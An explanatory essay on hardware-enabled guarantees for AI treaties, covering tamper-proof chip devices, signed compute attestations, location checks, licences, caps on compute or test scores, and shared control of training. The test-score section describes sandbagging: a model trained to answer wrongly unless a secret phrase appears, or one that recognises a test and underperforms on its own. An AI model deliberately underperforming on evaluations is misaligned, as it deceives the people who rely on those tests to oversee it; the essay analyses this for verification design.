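Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the second of the three flexHEG reports, describe the device part by part.

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that measures the AI chip's work, applies the agreed test and signs the result. It needs only a fraction of the chip's computing power. To recheck samples of the work done by Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, it would ideally match one of that chip's 192 processing units. A small processor is easier to audit, and its designers can publish the plans without revealing an AI company's secrets. To guard against hidden flaws, a device could carry three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on a majority vote.

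In the more secure designs, the processor works through an interlock, a component on the only path for data into the AI chip. Each chip in a large cluster appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so the nature of the whole job is mainly visible in how data moves between chips. An interlock can observe that traffic without anyone having to trust the chip. The same design could therefore work with chips from rival countries, such as Nvidia's and Huawei's, if an agreement has to cover both.

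The interlock can also encrypt the data that leaves the device. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will communicate. Each guarantee processor then creates a temporary key and sends it, encrypted, to the approved recipients. A chip without the key cannot read the data, so it cannot join the cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting the traffic on an Nvidia H100's fast links to neighbouring chips would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11 per cent, which is a good reason to keep the memory inside the sealed case.

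The walls of that case, the secure enclosure, could contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties change if anyone cuts or drills through it. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in voltage or temperature, with a battery to keep them running if the power fails. If the sensors picked up an attack, the device would erase its secret keys and could no longer sign claims. It could also destroy the AI chip, for instance by discharging a capacitor through it. In Petrie and Aarne's first report, this tamper-response system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

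How drastically a chip must respond to tampering depends on the promise. If states only want to verify past behaviour, a case that shows damage may be enough, because inspectors can find the damage later. If they want to restrict future behaviour, the chip has to stop working before an attacker can remove the restriction. Otherwise a state could announce that it was leaving the agreement, break open its devices and use the chips without the restriction.

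Sealing AI chips makes them harder to cool and repair. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the enclosure. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 chips, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. A single case around a whole rack would probably be quicker to develop than a case for each chip, but it would need more repairs, and an attacker who got through it would reach every chip inside.

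### Following one claim

An attestation is a signed statement that a device produces. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. Each device holds a private key that its owner cannot read and shares a matching public key. The device signs its measurements with the private key, so anyone with the public key can confirm that the measurements came from that device and are unaltered.

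Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a state trains a model on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and averages 40 per cent of that for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The total is 10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 8,640,000, or about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the claim would reach the treaty partner as follows:

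1. The operator turns every chip off and on again to clear its memory. Each device creates a new session number and sets its counter to zero.
2. Each device counts the operations on its own chip, which reach about 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> by the end of the run.
3. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its device attaches a log of every chip that has contributed and how much. The receiving device adds any new chips to its own log and updates the counts that have risen.
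4. When the model is complete, a device adds up the log, compares the total with the cap and signs a statement that the model took less than 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.
5. The treaty partner checks the signature against a list of genuine devices' public keys.

The partner learns only that the total is below the cap.

The log has to list each chip separately because data travels back and forth between chips, and a single running total could count the same operations twice. If one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the total could reach 5,000 instead of 3,000. Even so, a log covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

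A state could try to cheat by splitting a large training run into several smaller ones. It would export a partly trained model and load it into the next run disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring auditors to approve large inputs, or having the devices delay them. With a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a three-month delay, a state would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

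The certificate also covers only one model. At full speed, the chips in the example could have performed 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the partner might suspect that a second model had used the spare capacity. To rule this out, the state would have to account for all of its chips' time, including idle periods, and show that no job broke the cap. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. It cannot cover chips without a device, so the partner would need another way to look for them.

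FLOP are comparatively easy to verify because many counts can be added into one total. To verify how a state trained a model, the devices might need a record of which operations ran and in what order. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips could generate a gigabyte of such records every second. In the long term, they would prefer to have the developer's software declare each operation as it happens, while the guarantee processors recompute random samples to catch false declarations. This would need considerable research. Simpler methods, such as giving auditors detailed logs, already exist, but they again risk exposing secrets.

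A zero-knowledge proof is another way to prove something about a computation without revealing the rest. It uses mathematics and could in theory verify some of these claims without new hardware. IFP, a Washington think tank, judges that such proofs still require far too much computation to be practical for AI.

### Checking where a chip is

A state could report honestly on its known data centres while moving some of their chips to a secret one. Location checks would make this harder. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 km away by fibre. Several landmarks can narrow the area further.

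A slow reply proves little, since congestion or an indirect cable route could explain it. The checker would have to assume the chip was somewhere it shouldn't be and ask for another test. O'Gara and colleagues worry more about replies that arrive too quickly. A cheat might use a private cable or a satellite link to make the chip seem closer than it is. Radio signals travel at about 300,000 km per second, so a chip that completes a 10-millisecond exchange could be up to 1,500 km from the landmark. The cheat could also copy the chip's private key to another chip near the landmark, so the key needs physical protection.

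These checks usually identify a country or region, not a building. That may be useful between rivals, because a state can show that its chips are where it promised without giving the other side precise targets. But a check that only places a chip somewhere in China would not reveal a move from a declared Chinese data centre to a secret one nearby. To detect such a move, the treaty would need a landmark close to each declared site, or encrypted links showing that the site's chips were still connected to one another.

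### Proof, rules and permission

A flexHEG device could be set up to leave the owner free, bind the owner to fixed rules, or require the owner to get someone else's permission. The table shows what would happen under each arrangement if a state tried to exceed an agreed cap on training.

| Arrangement | What happens to the forbidden run | Who can change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | It goes ahead, but the state cannot truthfully certify that it complied | The other governments, by how they respond |
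| Automatic ruleset | The devices block it | The parties authorised to change the rules |
| Binding commitment | The devices block it until the commitment expires | Nobody before the expiry date |
| Operating licence | It stops or slows down if the issuer refuses permission | The licence issuer |

Verification makes the fewest demands on states, because nobody gains the power to shut down anyone else's computers. But it gives no assurance about future behavior, so it does not solve Fearon's commitment problem. A ruleset or a binding commitment addresses that problem more directly. A binding commitment would let a state choose the rule for its own chips and prove to others that it could not revoke that rule. Petrie and colleagues suggest renewing each commitment well before it expires, so that a failure to renew gives the other side some warning.

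Someone must decide each time whether to grant an operating licence. O'Gara and colleagues divide the mechanism into a meter that tracks use, a signed licence that permits a set amount of work, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when the licence runs out. Each licence contains the chip's own number and a serial number that rises with every renewal, so the owner cannot share the licence or use it twice. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra features on some of its processors. A licence is more reliable than a remote "off" signal because the chip's owner could block the signal.

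Expiring software works in a similar way. Petrie and colleagues describe a device that blocks its AI chip unless the owner updates its firmware (the basic software that controls the device) every three months. These updates would both repair security flaws and carry new rules. A state could still ignore an unwelcome update for up to three months while its chips kept running. Shorter intervals would reduce this delay, but they would make each state more dependent on whoever signs the updates.

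A fallback ruleset could reduce this dependence by letting chips keep running small or clearly safe jobs after a licence expires. However, if nobody can revoke the fallback, there is no way to force owners to fix a flaw in it.

### Adapting old parts or designing new chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to build these functions. The quickest rely on security features that chips already have.

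| Option | What engineers would change | Main weakness | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Programs on the ordinary processors that manage AI chips | The owner can run other software instead | Soonest, starting with audits of signed logs |
| Firmware | Code that the manufacturer signs and the device checks at start-up | A skilled attacker with physical access may bypass the check | Two to four years for a full system, if integration is easy |
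| Retrofitted hardware | A network card or another replaceable part | An attacker may separate it from the AI chip | Two to four years, if integration is easy |
| Integrated hardware | The AI chip or its circuit board | It cannot reach chips already in use | 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips at the frontier |

The software option uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can attest to which program is running. It could support verification but not enforcement. Firmware could also support enforcement by requiring a licence, but only with help from the component makers. In one known attack, an intruder disturbs the voltage at the exact moment the device checks a signature, causing it to accept forged code.

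Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising part for outside engineers to adapt. It already handles traffic between servers, often has its own encryption hardware, and can come from a different manufacturer than the AI chip. Amazon, for example, replaces Nvidia's card with its own in some systems. Retrofitting could also extend an agreement to the older or domestic chips that Chinese companies use because they cannot buy Nvidia's newest ones. Without retrofitting, the agreement might cover the American side's hardware years before China's.

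Integrated hardware would offer the best protection, because signals that stay inside a chip are hard to intercept. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding it to every leading design would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old ones at the frontier. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would finish between the second half of 2030 and late 2034.

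### What engineers have demonstrated

Engineers have demonstrated several of the functions separately, and the location check has the clearest result. Transformer's September 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips, with ordinary Google cloud servers as the landmarks. IAPS estimated that worldwide coverage would need 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, which is trivial beside the cost of the chips. The demonstration showed that existing chips can take part in the test, which is much easier than resisting a government determined to fake the answer.

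Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use in detail. Power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes and could help identify the type of job the chip is running. They would work best as a check on other evidence, since they cannot show what a model has learned.

Petrie and colleagues report that developers have also used existing secure processors to prototype a private test of a model. The tester does not see the model, the model's developer does not see the questions, and both receive the score. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab have been working on signed records of how a developer trained a model. These projects address the claims that rivals would need to verify, but they rely on commercial hardware whose makers do not promise protection against a sophisticated physical attack.

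The harder task is to combine a trustworthy processor, a sealed case and automatic checks on thousands of chips at once. IFP has proposed a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype of the whole system that can be demonstrated under realistic conditions. Chip companies would then have to turn it into a product. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies are building this decade. If IFP's programme started in December 2026, it would deliver its prototype at the end of 2029, when many of those data centres would already be running.

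## Could caps on computing power or test scores keep rivals level?

A chip could certify that a training run stayed under an agreed limit, but states would still have to choose limits that kept them level. Aarne and Petrie suggest four kinds of cap, and states could combine them.

| What the cap limits | Does it need flexHEGs? | What it would equalise | What would escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to each training run, such as FLOP, data or model size | Yes, for private proof or automatic blocking | The scale of the largest runs | Better algorithms and data, and spare compute |
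| All the compute in a country's data centres | No, if states can track chips from the factory | Compute for training, research and inference together | Better algorithms and data |
| Scores on capability tests | Yes, to test a model without exposing it | The measured skills of the best models | Skills the tests miss, and the number of copies in use |
| The size of armed forces | No | Stocks of weapons such as drones | Cyberattacks, better planning and economic growth |

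### Limits on each training run

Aarne and Petrie consider a cap on training inputs relatively feasible. Such a cap would stop a state from pulling ahead by training on a larger scale than its rivals. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that growth in training compute explains most progress at the frontier. Over the period it covers, frontier training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold, while improvements shared across the industry made training only 7.5 times more efficient.

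A cap equalises two states only if both can reach it. If the cap is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and the laggard can reach only 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the leader can still train with five times as much compute. A very low cap would bind everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to postpone superintelligence, has drafted a treaty with thresholds of 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, described in MIRI's *Article IV*. But the leader would keep any stronger models it had trained before the treaty.

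Limits on model size or data are easier to get round than limits on FLOP. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A data cap would limit how much data developers use, but much recent progress may come from better data, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

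FLOP caps have loopholes too. According to Ansari, developers could fine-tune a finished model, which usually takes less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, or enlarge it after the counted run has ended. They could also train a model above the threshold, never release it, and distil it into one below the threshold. A treaty could close some of these loopholes by covering unreleased models and counting all the compute that went into a model's predecessors.

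### Equal caps and unequal research

Even a perfectly enforced cap on the computing power used in each training run leaves a state free to use its other chips for research. Suppose two states both train at a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but one has five times the total compute and spends the surplus on AI systems that look for better algorithms. Its algorithms might then become, say, three times as efficient each year, while its rival's become twice as efficient.

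Researchers describe the result using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. After one year, the two states' effective compute is 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. After two years, it is 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, though neither state has broken the cap.

Most current estimates put algorithmic progress at a faster rate than this, though they are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the gain at roughly four- to eightfold a year. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho gave a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent range from 2 to 50.

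These figures describe the AI field as a whole, and none shows how much faster a state with five times the compute would improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of an agreement to pause AI, assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of progress. By that rule, a state with five times the research compute would progress √5, or about 2.2, times as fast. The table applies this ratio to three possible rates of progress for the rival, and assumes that neither state learns from the other.

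| Rival's yearly efficiency gain | Leader's yearly efficiency gain | Leader's advantage after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4.7× | 5.5 to 1 |
| 3× | 11.7× | 15 to 1 |
| 10× | 172× | About 300 to 1 |

The last row is hard to believe, and the figures in the other rows are probably too high, because discoveries spread to rivals. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind the leader initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If every discovery reached the rival within six months, the leader's advantage could never exceed six months of its own progress. In the middle row, the advantage would then be at most 3.4 to 1 instead of 15 to 1.

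It is also unclear how much AI research systems speed up the search for algorithms. In *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no appreciable acceleration in the public record of algorithmic optimisation. METR called this something of a puzzle, given the many announcements from AI companies. The companies' unpublished work might show more acceleration.

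The cap itself might also slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which capabilities eventually stop rising once training compute stops growing, however good the algorithms become. The experiments behind this idea were tiny compared with frontier training, so basing a treaty on them would be risky.

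These effects would shrink the gap but not close it, because developers already differ greatly in skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that one developer may need up to 61 times as much compute as another to reach the same capability. Two states could therefore obey the same cap and still have very unequal models.

### Does algorithmic progress defeat compute limits?

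Critics of compute thresholds usually object more broadly that a fixed limit on FLOP permits ever more capable models as algorithms improve. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today will take about 10<sup>25</sup> in two years and 10<sup>24</sup> in four. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that a single consumer chip might eventually be enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could tighten their thresholds, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress.

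Aarne and Petrie reply that the same advances usually make large training runs more efficient too. Whoever has the most compute should therefore stay ahead, and can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. An agreement would only have to govern the most advanced models at any given time, rather than enforce a fixed limit forever.

This is a good answer to the worry that a small state or a terrorist group will overtake the major powers. It is much less reassuring to a major power with fewer chips, which would stay behind for the same reason. A cap on each training run stops the leader from putting all its chips into one model, but the leader can still use them to improve its algorithms.

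States could also try to limit the research. Barnett thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some such limits, and suggests tracking leading researchers and interviewing them regularly. Interviews would achieve much less once AI systems did the research. Inspectors would then have to distinguish AI research from everything else a country's chips were doing, which would expose far more of its computing than a count of FLOP would.

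### Spreading out training and relying on inference

A state might also evade a cap by splitting a training run across many small sites. Suppose an agreement exempts clusters of 100 chips or fewer. At the chip speeds in the earlier example, a thousand 100-chip clusters could together perform 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days if the links between them caused no delay.

Real network links between sites cause delay, but developers have learned to use them less. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and the machines training one of them, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Nobody knows whether models trained this way can keep up with the frontier. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone will ever train a very powerful model on large numbers of home computers, and they expect flexHEG devices to detect distributed training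 on the chips they guard. The danger comes from data-centre chips that lack these devices. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering their permitted size, though a lower size limit would mean tracking many more sites.

The shift towards inference is a bigger problem for a training cap. Since reasoning models appeared, developers have improved answers by letting a model work on each problem for longer. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on refining a smaller model, according to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A FLOP cap would therefore have ranked GPT-4.5 above its successor. According to the same analysis, GPT-6 would probably need more compute again, so training scale may still matter a great deal.

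Developers can partly substitute training compute for inference compute, and vice versa. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut the inference compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about ten. If the reverse holds equally well, a state that the cap barred from a much larger training run could match that run's performance by using about ten times the inference compute, which would be easier for the state with more chips.

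### Limits on a country's total compute

A cap on a country's total data-centre compute would address the surplus directly, because a state with no more chips than its rival could not devote more compute to training, research and inference all at once. Aarne and Petrie propose this cap to weaken the feedback loops that a limit on individual runs would leave in place. It would work with any mixture of training and inference, and inspectors would not need to know what each chip was doing.

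It would also cost much more, because the chips that train frontier models also serve businesses, hospitals and universities. The leader would have to give up ordinary economic uses of AI to remove a military threat. Plan A, an imagined agreement between the United States and China from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is meant to reduce that cost. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on a podcast, countries would use a cap-and-trade system to limit compute growth to one doubling a year. But if both countries doubled their compute every year, a 5 to 1 lead would remain, and a state that could buy allowances from others might increase its share.

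Gan's model suggests another reason to limit the total. If both sides pause training but keep installing chips, a state that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster. In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start of the pause, but less than six if it cheated two years in. The other side would have less time to respond, and by the nineteenth month the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation was worth. The exact timing depends on invented payoffs, but the same problem arises under any agreement that limits training without limiting the stock of chips.

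The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that the whole approach miscategorises AI, which is a general-purpose technology rather than a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It says countries compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. This is a serious objection to capping weapons or individual models, but it has less force against a cap on total compute, because compute is one of the inputs the institute lists.

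### Limits on test scores

States could instead cap what their models can do. They would agree on a set of tests, and a flexHEG device would block any model that scored too high or refuse to certify it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a version in which the United States and China raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount. Better algorithms would not defeat such a cap, because it would apply to the finished model.

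The first difficulty is deciding what to test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall capability index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. In software engineering, however, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra 164. A ceiling of 165 on the overall index would have blocked Astra and allowed Fable 5.1, the stronger model in software engineering. That could easily be the wrong choice in an agreement meant to prevent cyberattacks. Separate limits for each skill would help, but governments would have to agree on which skills matter and might have to reveal what they fear most.

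A cap on test scores would also give a state a reason to make its best model do badly on tests, whereas companies now tune their models to do well. The state could train its model to give wrong answers unless a question contained a secret phrase. A model might also recognise a test and underperform without being asked to. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. Aarne and Petrie consider this kind of cap technically quite difficult because the tests would have to work against a developer trying to defeat them.

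Even an accurate score can go out of date. After the test, the developer might fine-tune the model, connect it to better tools or let it use more computing power on each answer. The agreement would have to specify how much of this inference compute the testers could use, and require a new test after every significant change. FlexHEG devices could help by tying a certificate to one exact version of a model and running only that version.

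Even with perfect tests, a cap on test scores would not limit how many copies of a model each state could run. It would therefore work better alongside a cap on total compute, though each cap would add its own costs and disputes.

### Limits on armed forces

The last scheme would limit what states build with AI, rather than AI itself. As Lamberth and Scharre (2023) explain, some arms control agreements ban a weapon but allow access to the underlying technology. Aarne and Petrie imagine states agreeing to keep their military capabilities at roughly today's level, for example by promising not to build huge fleets of drones. Other states could check much of this compliance without special chips, since factories and large stocks of weapons are hard to hide.

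The scheme works only if a state has to build large numbers of new machines before its AI gives it a military advantage. It would do little to stop a state from gaining an advantage through cyberattacks, much better strategy or very effective persuasion, which might need no new equipment. Civilian drones are also a problem, because a state could build a large delivery fleet and convert it to military use in a crisis.

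Over a longer period, economic growth could undermine the cap. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be about nine times what it was at the start. The two countries might still have equal armed forces, but China would know that the United States could rearm much faster if the agreement ended. This is a commitment problem of the kind Fearon described, and a military cap would only postpone it.

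### The Washington Naval Treaty

In the best-known attempt to fix a ratio of power between rivals, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in 1922 limiting the total tonnage of their battleships and battlecruisers in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000. The treaty also capped aircraft carriers and, with a few exceptions, stopped battleship construction for ten years. Compliance was easy to check, partly because, as MIRI points out, the treaty named the ships to be scrapped.

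For cruisers, the treaty limited each ship to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but set no limit on how many a navy could build. The powers were soon building cruisers close to the maximum size, and competition moved to these and other smaller ships. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a cruiser limit. In 1930, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed to cap their cruisers, destroyers and submarines at a conference in London.

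A FLOP cap on each training run would resemble the 1922 cruiser rule, because it would limit the size of each run but not the number of runs. A cap on total compute would be closer to the battleship rule. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* objects that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". That is true if the aim is to measure a model's capability, but the combined performance of a country's chips comes fairly close. It would be an imperfect measure, but so was tonnage, which took no account of a crew's skill.

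The naval ratio ended because Japan would no longer accept it. The 1922 treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American total, but many Japanese naval officers had wanted 70 per cent, and by 1934 Japan was demanding equality. The United States and Britain refused. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in December 1934, and the limits expired two years later. R Street concludes that the treaty favoured the party willing to abandon it, since the others had organised their navies around limits that Japan no longer recognised.

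R Street's conclusion omits that the battleship limits worked well for more than a decade and that Japan gave plenty of warning before leaving them. Battleships also took years to build, so the other powers had time to respond. An AI agreement might give them far less time. A state with data centres already running could leave a training cap and begin a larger run the same day, unless its chips enforced a notice period. Escaping a cap on total compute would take longer because the state would first have to obtain more chips.

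### Who would set an AI ratio, and from what baseline?

The negotiators of 1922 started from existing fleets, but they had to decide which ships counted. The American proposal would have scrapped Japan's new battleship *Mutsu* as unfinished. Japan insisted it was complete and kept it, and in return the United States and Britain could each add two modern battleships. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have the same argument about data centres under construction, with much more at stake because compute grows so fast. If one state doubled its compute every six months and the other every year, a ratio of 4 to 1 would become 8 to 1 after a year's delay.

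A ratio based on existing chips would preserve the leader's advantage, which fits Aarne and Petrie's aim of upholding the current balance. The laggard, however, would have to accept second place in writing, as Japan did. Equal limits would be simpler and more attractive to the laggard. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would probably see an enforced tie as a gain because it is currently behind. The leader would have to cut back or wait while its rival caught up.

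Equality would also make cheating more dangerous. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind and has much less compute needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. With as much compute as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A compute ratio that left one state modestly ahead might therefore be easier to police than parity, though harder for the other state to accept.

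No existing institution has the authority to set the thresholds. Aarne and Petrie expect the member states to set them by consensus and renegotiate them as technology changes, perhaps through an international body. The largest powers would probably decide, since a country that makes its own chips could always reject the thresholds.

Governments would also be bargaining over property they mostly do not own. The commentator Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, whereas the states that signed the 1922 naval treaty owned their navies. Washington would have to divide its national allowance among competing firms. It would also have to agree with Beijing on whether an American company's data centre in a third country counts towards the American total or the host's.

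## Could states share models, veto each other's training or build AI together?

Under caps, each state would build its own models within a limit. A lagging state might prefer to use the leader's models, have a say over what the leader builds next, or own part of a joint project. Aarne and Petrie suggest that model sharing and vetoes over training could grow into a joint project over time.

### Sharing a model without handing it over

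The simplest way to share a model is to send a copy of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. But anyone with the weights can retrain the model, remove its safeguards or pass it on. Controlled deployment would let another state run the model without being able to do any of this. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer's devices encrypt the finished model with the public keys of particular devices in the other state's data centres.
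2. Those devices decrypt the model inside their sealed cases, where nobody can read the weights, and run it only with the safeguards that the developer attached.
3. The other state sends its questions and receives the answers, and the developer sees neither.
4. The permission has no expiry date, so the other state can go on using the model even if relations break down.

Petrie and colleagues describe this as irrevocable, private "black box" access. With an ordinary AI subscription, the company can read the queries and close the account. A laggard would probably care most that the access is irrevocable. That would ease the commitment problem Fearon described, because the leader would hand the model over at the start.

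The leader takes a risk by sharing a model, because nobody can recall it if it later proves useful for making a biological weapon. Stealing a model may also be easier than breaking a training cap. Training a frontier model in secret would require compromising many devices, but Aarne and Petrie note that compromising a single device might be enough to extract a finished model.

In principle, the leader's chips could enforce sharing by blocking a new model from running until the laggard had received it. Aarne and Petrie think this would be difficult without an escrow agent, a trusted third party that manages the exchange. The problem is probably that either side could cheat. If the chips required a signed receipt, the laggard could withhold it and stop the leader from using its own model. Without that requirement, the leader could start using the model and then block the transfer. An escrow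 agent could hold an encrypted copy and release it to both sides at once, but rival powers might not trust any institution to do this.

Aarne and Petrie therefore expect states to promise to share models, perhaps at a market price, and to enforce that promise by means other than the chips. The chips would still help, because their signed logs could prove which devices had received a model.

Access to the same model would leave several inequalities:

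- **Scale.** A state with five times as many chips could run five times as many copies.
- **Delay.** If the leader's algorithms become three times as efficient each year and it shares each model after six months, its own newest model will have about 1.7 times the effective compute of the one it shares.
- **Knowledge.** The laggard would not learn how to build the model, and if the agreement ended it would have only the last version it received.
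- **Permitted uses.** The developer chooses the safeguards. If they rule out military planning, the laggard gets economic benefits but little security.

The laggard would also have to trust a model that it could not inspect for hidden faults. But if the safeguards allowed it, the laggard could use the model for its own AI research, which would weaken the feedback loop that makes a small lead grow. Sharing would preserve a balance much better alongside a cap on total compute, because the cap would address the difference in scale.

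### A veto as a source of leverage

A mutual veto over training would give the lagging state influence over models that do not exist yet. Aarne and Petrie describe a broad and a narrow version.

Under the broad veto, each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute by refusing to renew the licences that compute needs to operate. This version is simpler to build because a device only has to check a signature and a clock. But refusing would stop hospitals and banks from using AI, as well as the laboratory that caused the alarm. A government might hesitate to make such a drastic threat, and its rival might not believe it.

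The narrow veto would cover only training runs that push the frontier, or much larger deployments of existing models. The threat would be more proportionate to the dispute, but the devices would have to detect a frontier run, and the other governments would need enough information to judge it. Sastry and colleagues noted in their 2024 discussion of shared control of training that providing this information could be a problem because the details may be commercially sensitive. A flexHEG certificate could verify the amount of compute, but not whether the finished model would threaten a rival government's submarines.

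Aarne and Petrie expect either veto to serve mainly as a threat. Suppose the leader wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its last one. The laggard refuses to sign until the leader agrees to share the model through controlled deployment. The leader would rather share the model than cancel the run, so it agrees and the run goes ahead. They compare this to deterrence by threatened sabotage, but without the physical destruction.

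Unlike most of a laggard's other sources of leverage, a veto need not weaken as the gap grows. The laggard's army may become obsolete, but its signature will still be required as long as the leader's chips enforce the rule. The laggard would therefore have less reason to fight early, while it still could.

However, a government could use the same leverage in a quarrel over tariffs or territory. Sastry and colleagues also warn of "vetocracy", in which so many parties can block decisions that the vetoes harm even the goals they were meant to serve. They consider shared control speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme circumstances. They compare it to the locks on nuclear weapons, which several authorised people must open together. Those people normally work for the same government, though, and rivals who controlled access to each other's computers would have much more reason to refuse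 permission.

### Who has to sign

The signing rules determine whether a veto protects a state or exposes it to blackmail. Aarne and Petrie start with a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, who must all sign any change to the ruleset. Each ruleset expires after a set period, such as three months. If the approvers cannot agree on a replacement, a smaller number of them can extend the current one.

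Requiring unanimity protects each approver from rules aimed at it. But it lets the approver most willing to take risks limit how strict the rules can be, and each additional approver slows agreement.

The alternative is to require only *k* of *n* votes. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, and a major state had only three, the others could vote to slow down the type of chip it mainly uses or make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes on their own. A state might accept fewer if it was more worried about another country becoming too powerful, since a supermajority could restrain that country too.

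Suppose three blocs, A, B and C, must all sign any new ruleset. The current one is about to expire, and they cannot agree on the next. The outcome then depends heavily on the rule for extensions.

| Signatures needed for an extension | Can one bloc force a shutdown? | Can two blocs force a shutdown? | Can one bloc secretly keep old rules in force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | No | Yes |
| Two | No | Yes | Only with another bloc's help |
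| Three | Yes | Yes | Only with both other blocs' help |

If an extension needs three signatures, C can refuse to sign, and every chip, including C's own, will lock when the ruleset expires. If A has 60 per cent of the chips, B 25 per cent and C 15 per cent, A loses the use of four times as many chips as C. But if C has secretly found a way round the devices on its own chips, it loses nothing. Aarne and Petrie regard this as especially dangerous, because C could then gain an enormous lead by refusing to sign.

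If an extension needs two signatures, A and B can keep everything running without C. They can also threaten to let the ruleset expire unless C gives them what they want. But as long as one extension covers every chip in the world, A and B would lose 85 per cent of the chips by carrying out this threat and C would lose only 15 per cent, so C might not believe it.

The threat becomes far more credible if the signatures apply to individual chips, as operating licences can. A and B could then sign for each other's chips but not C's, shutting down C with almost no harm to themselves. C would have to give in or find a way round its devices.

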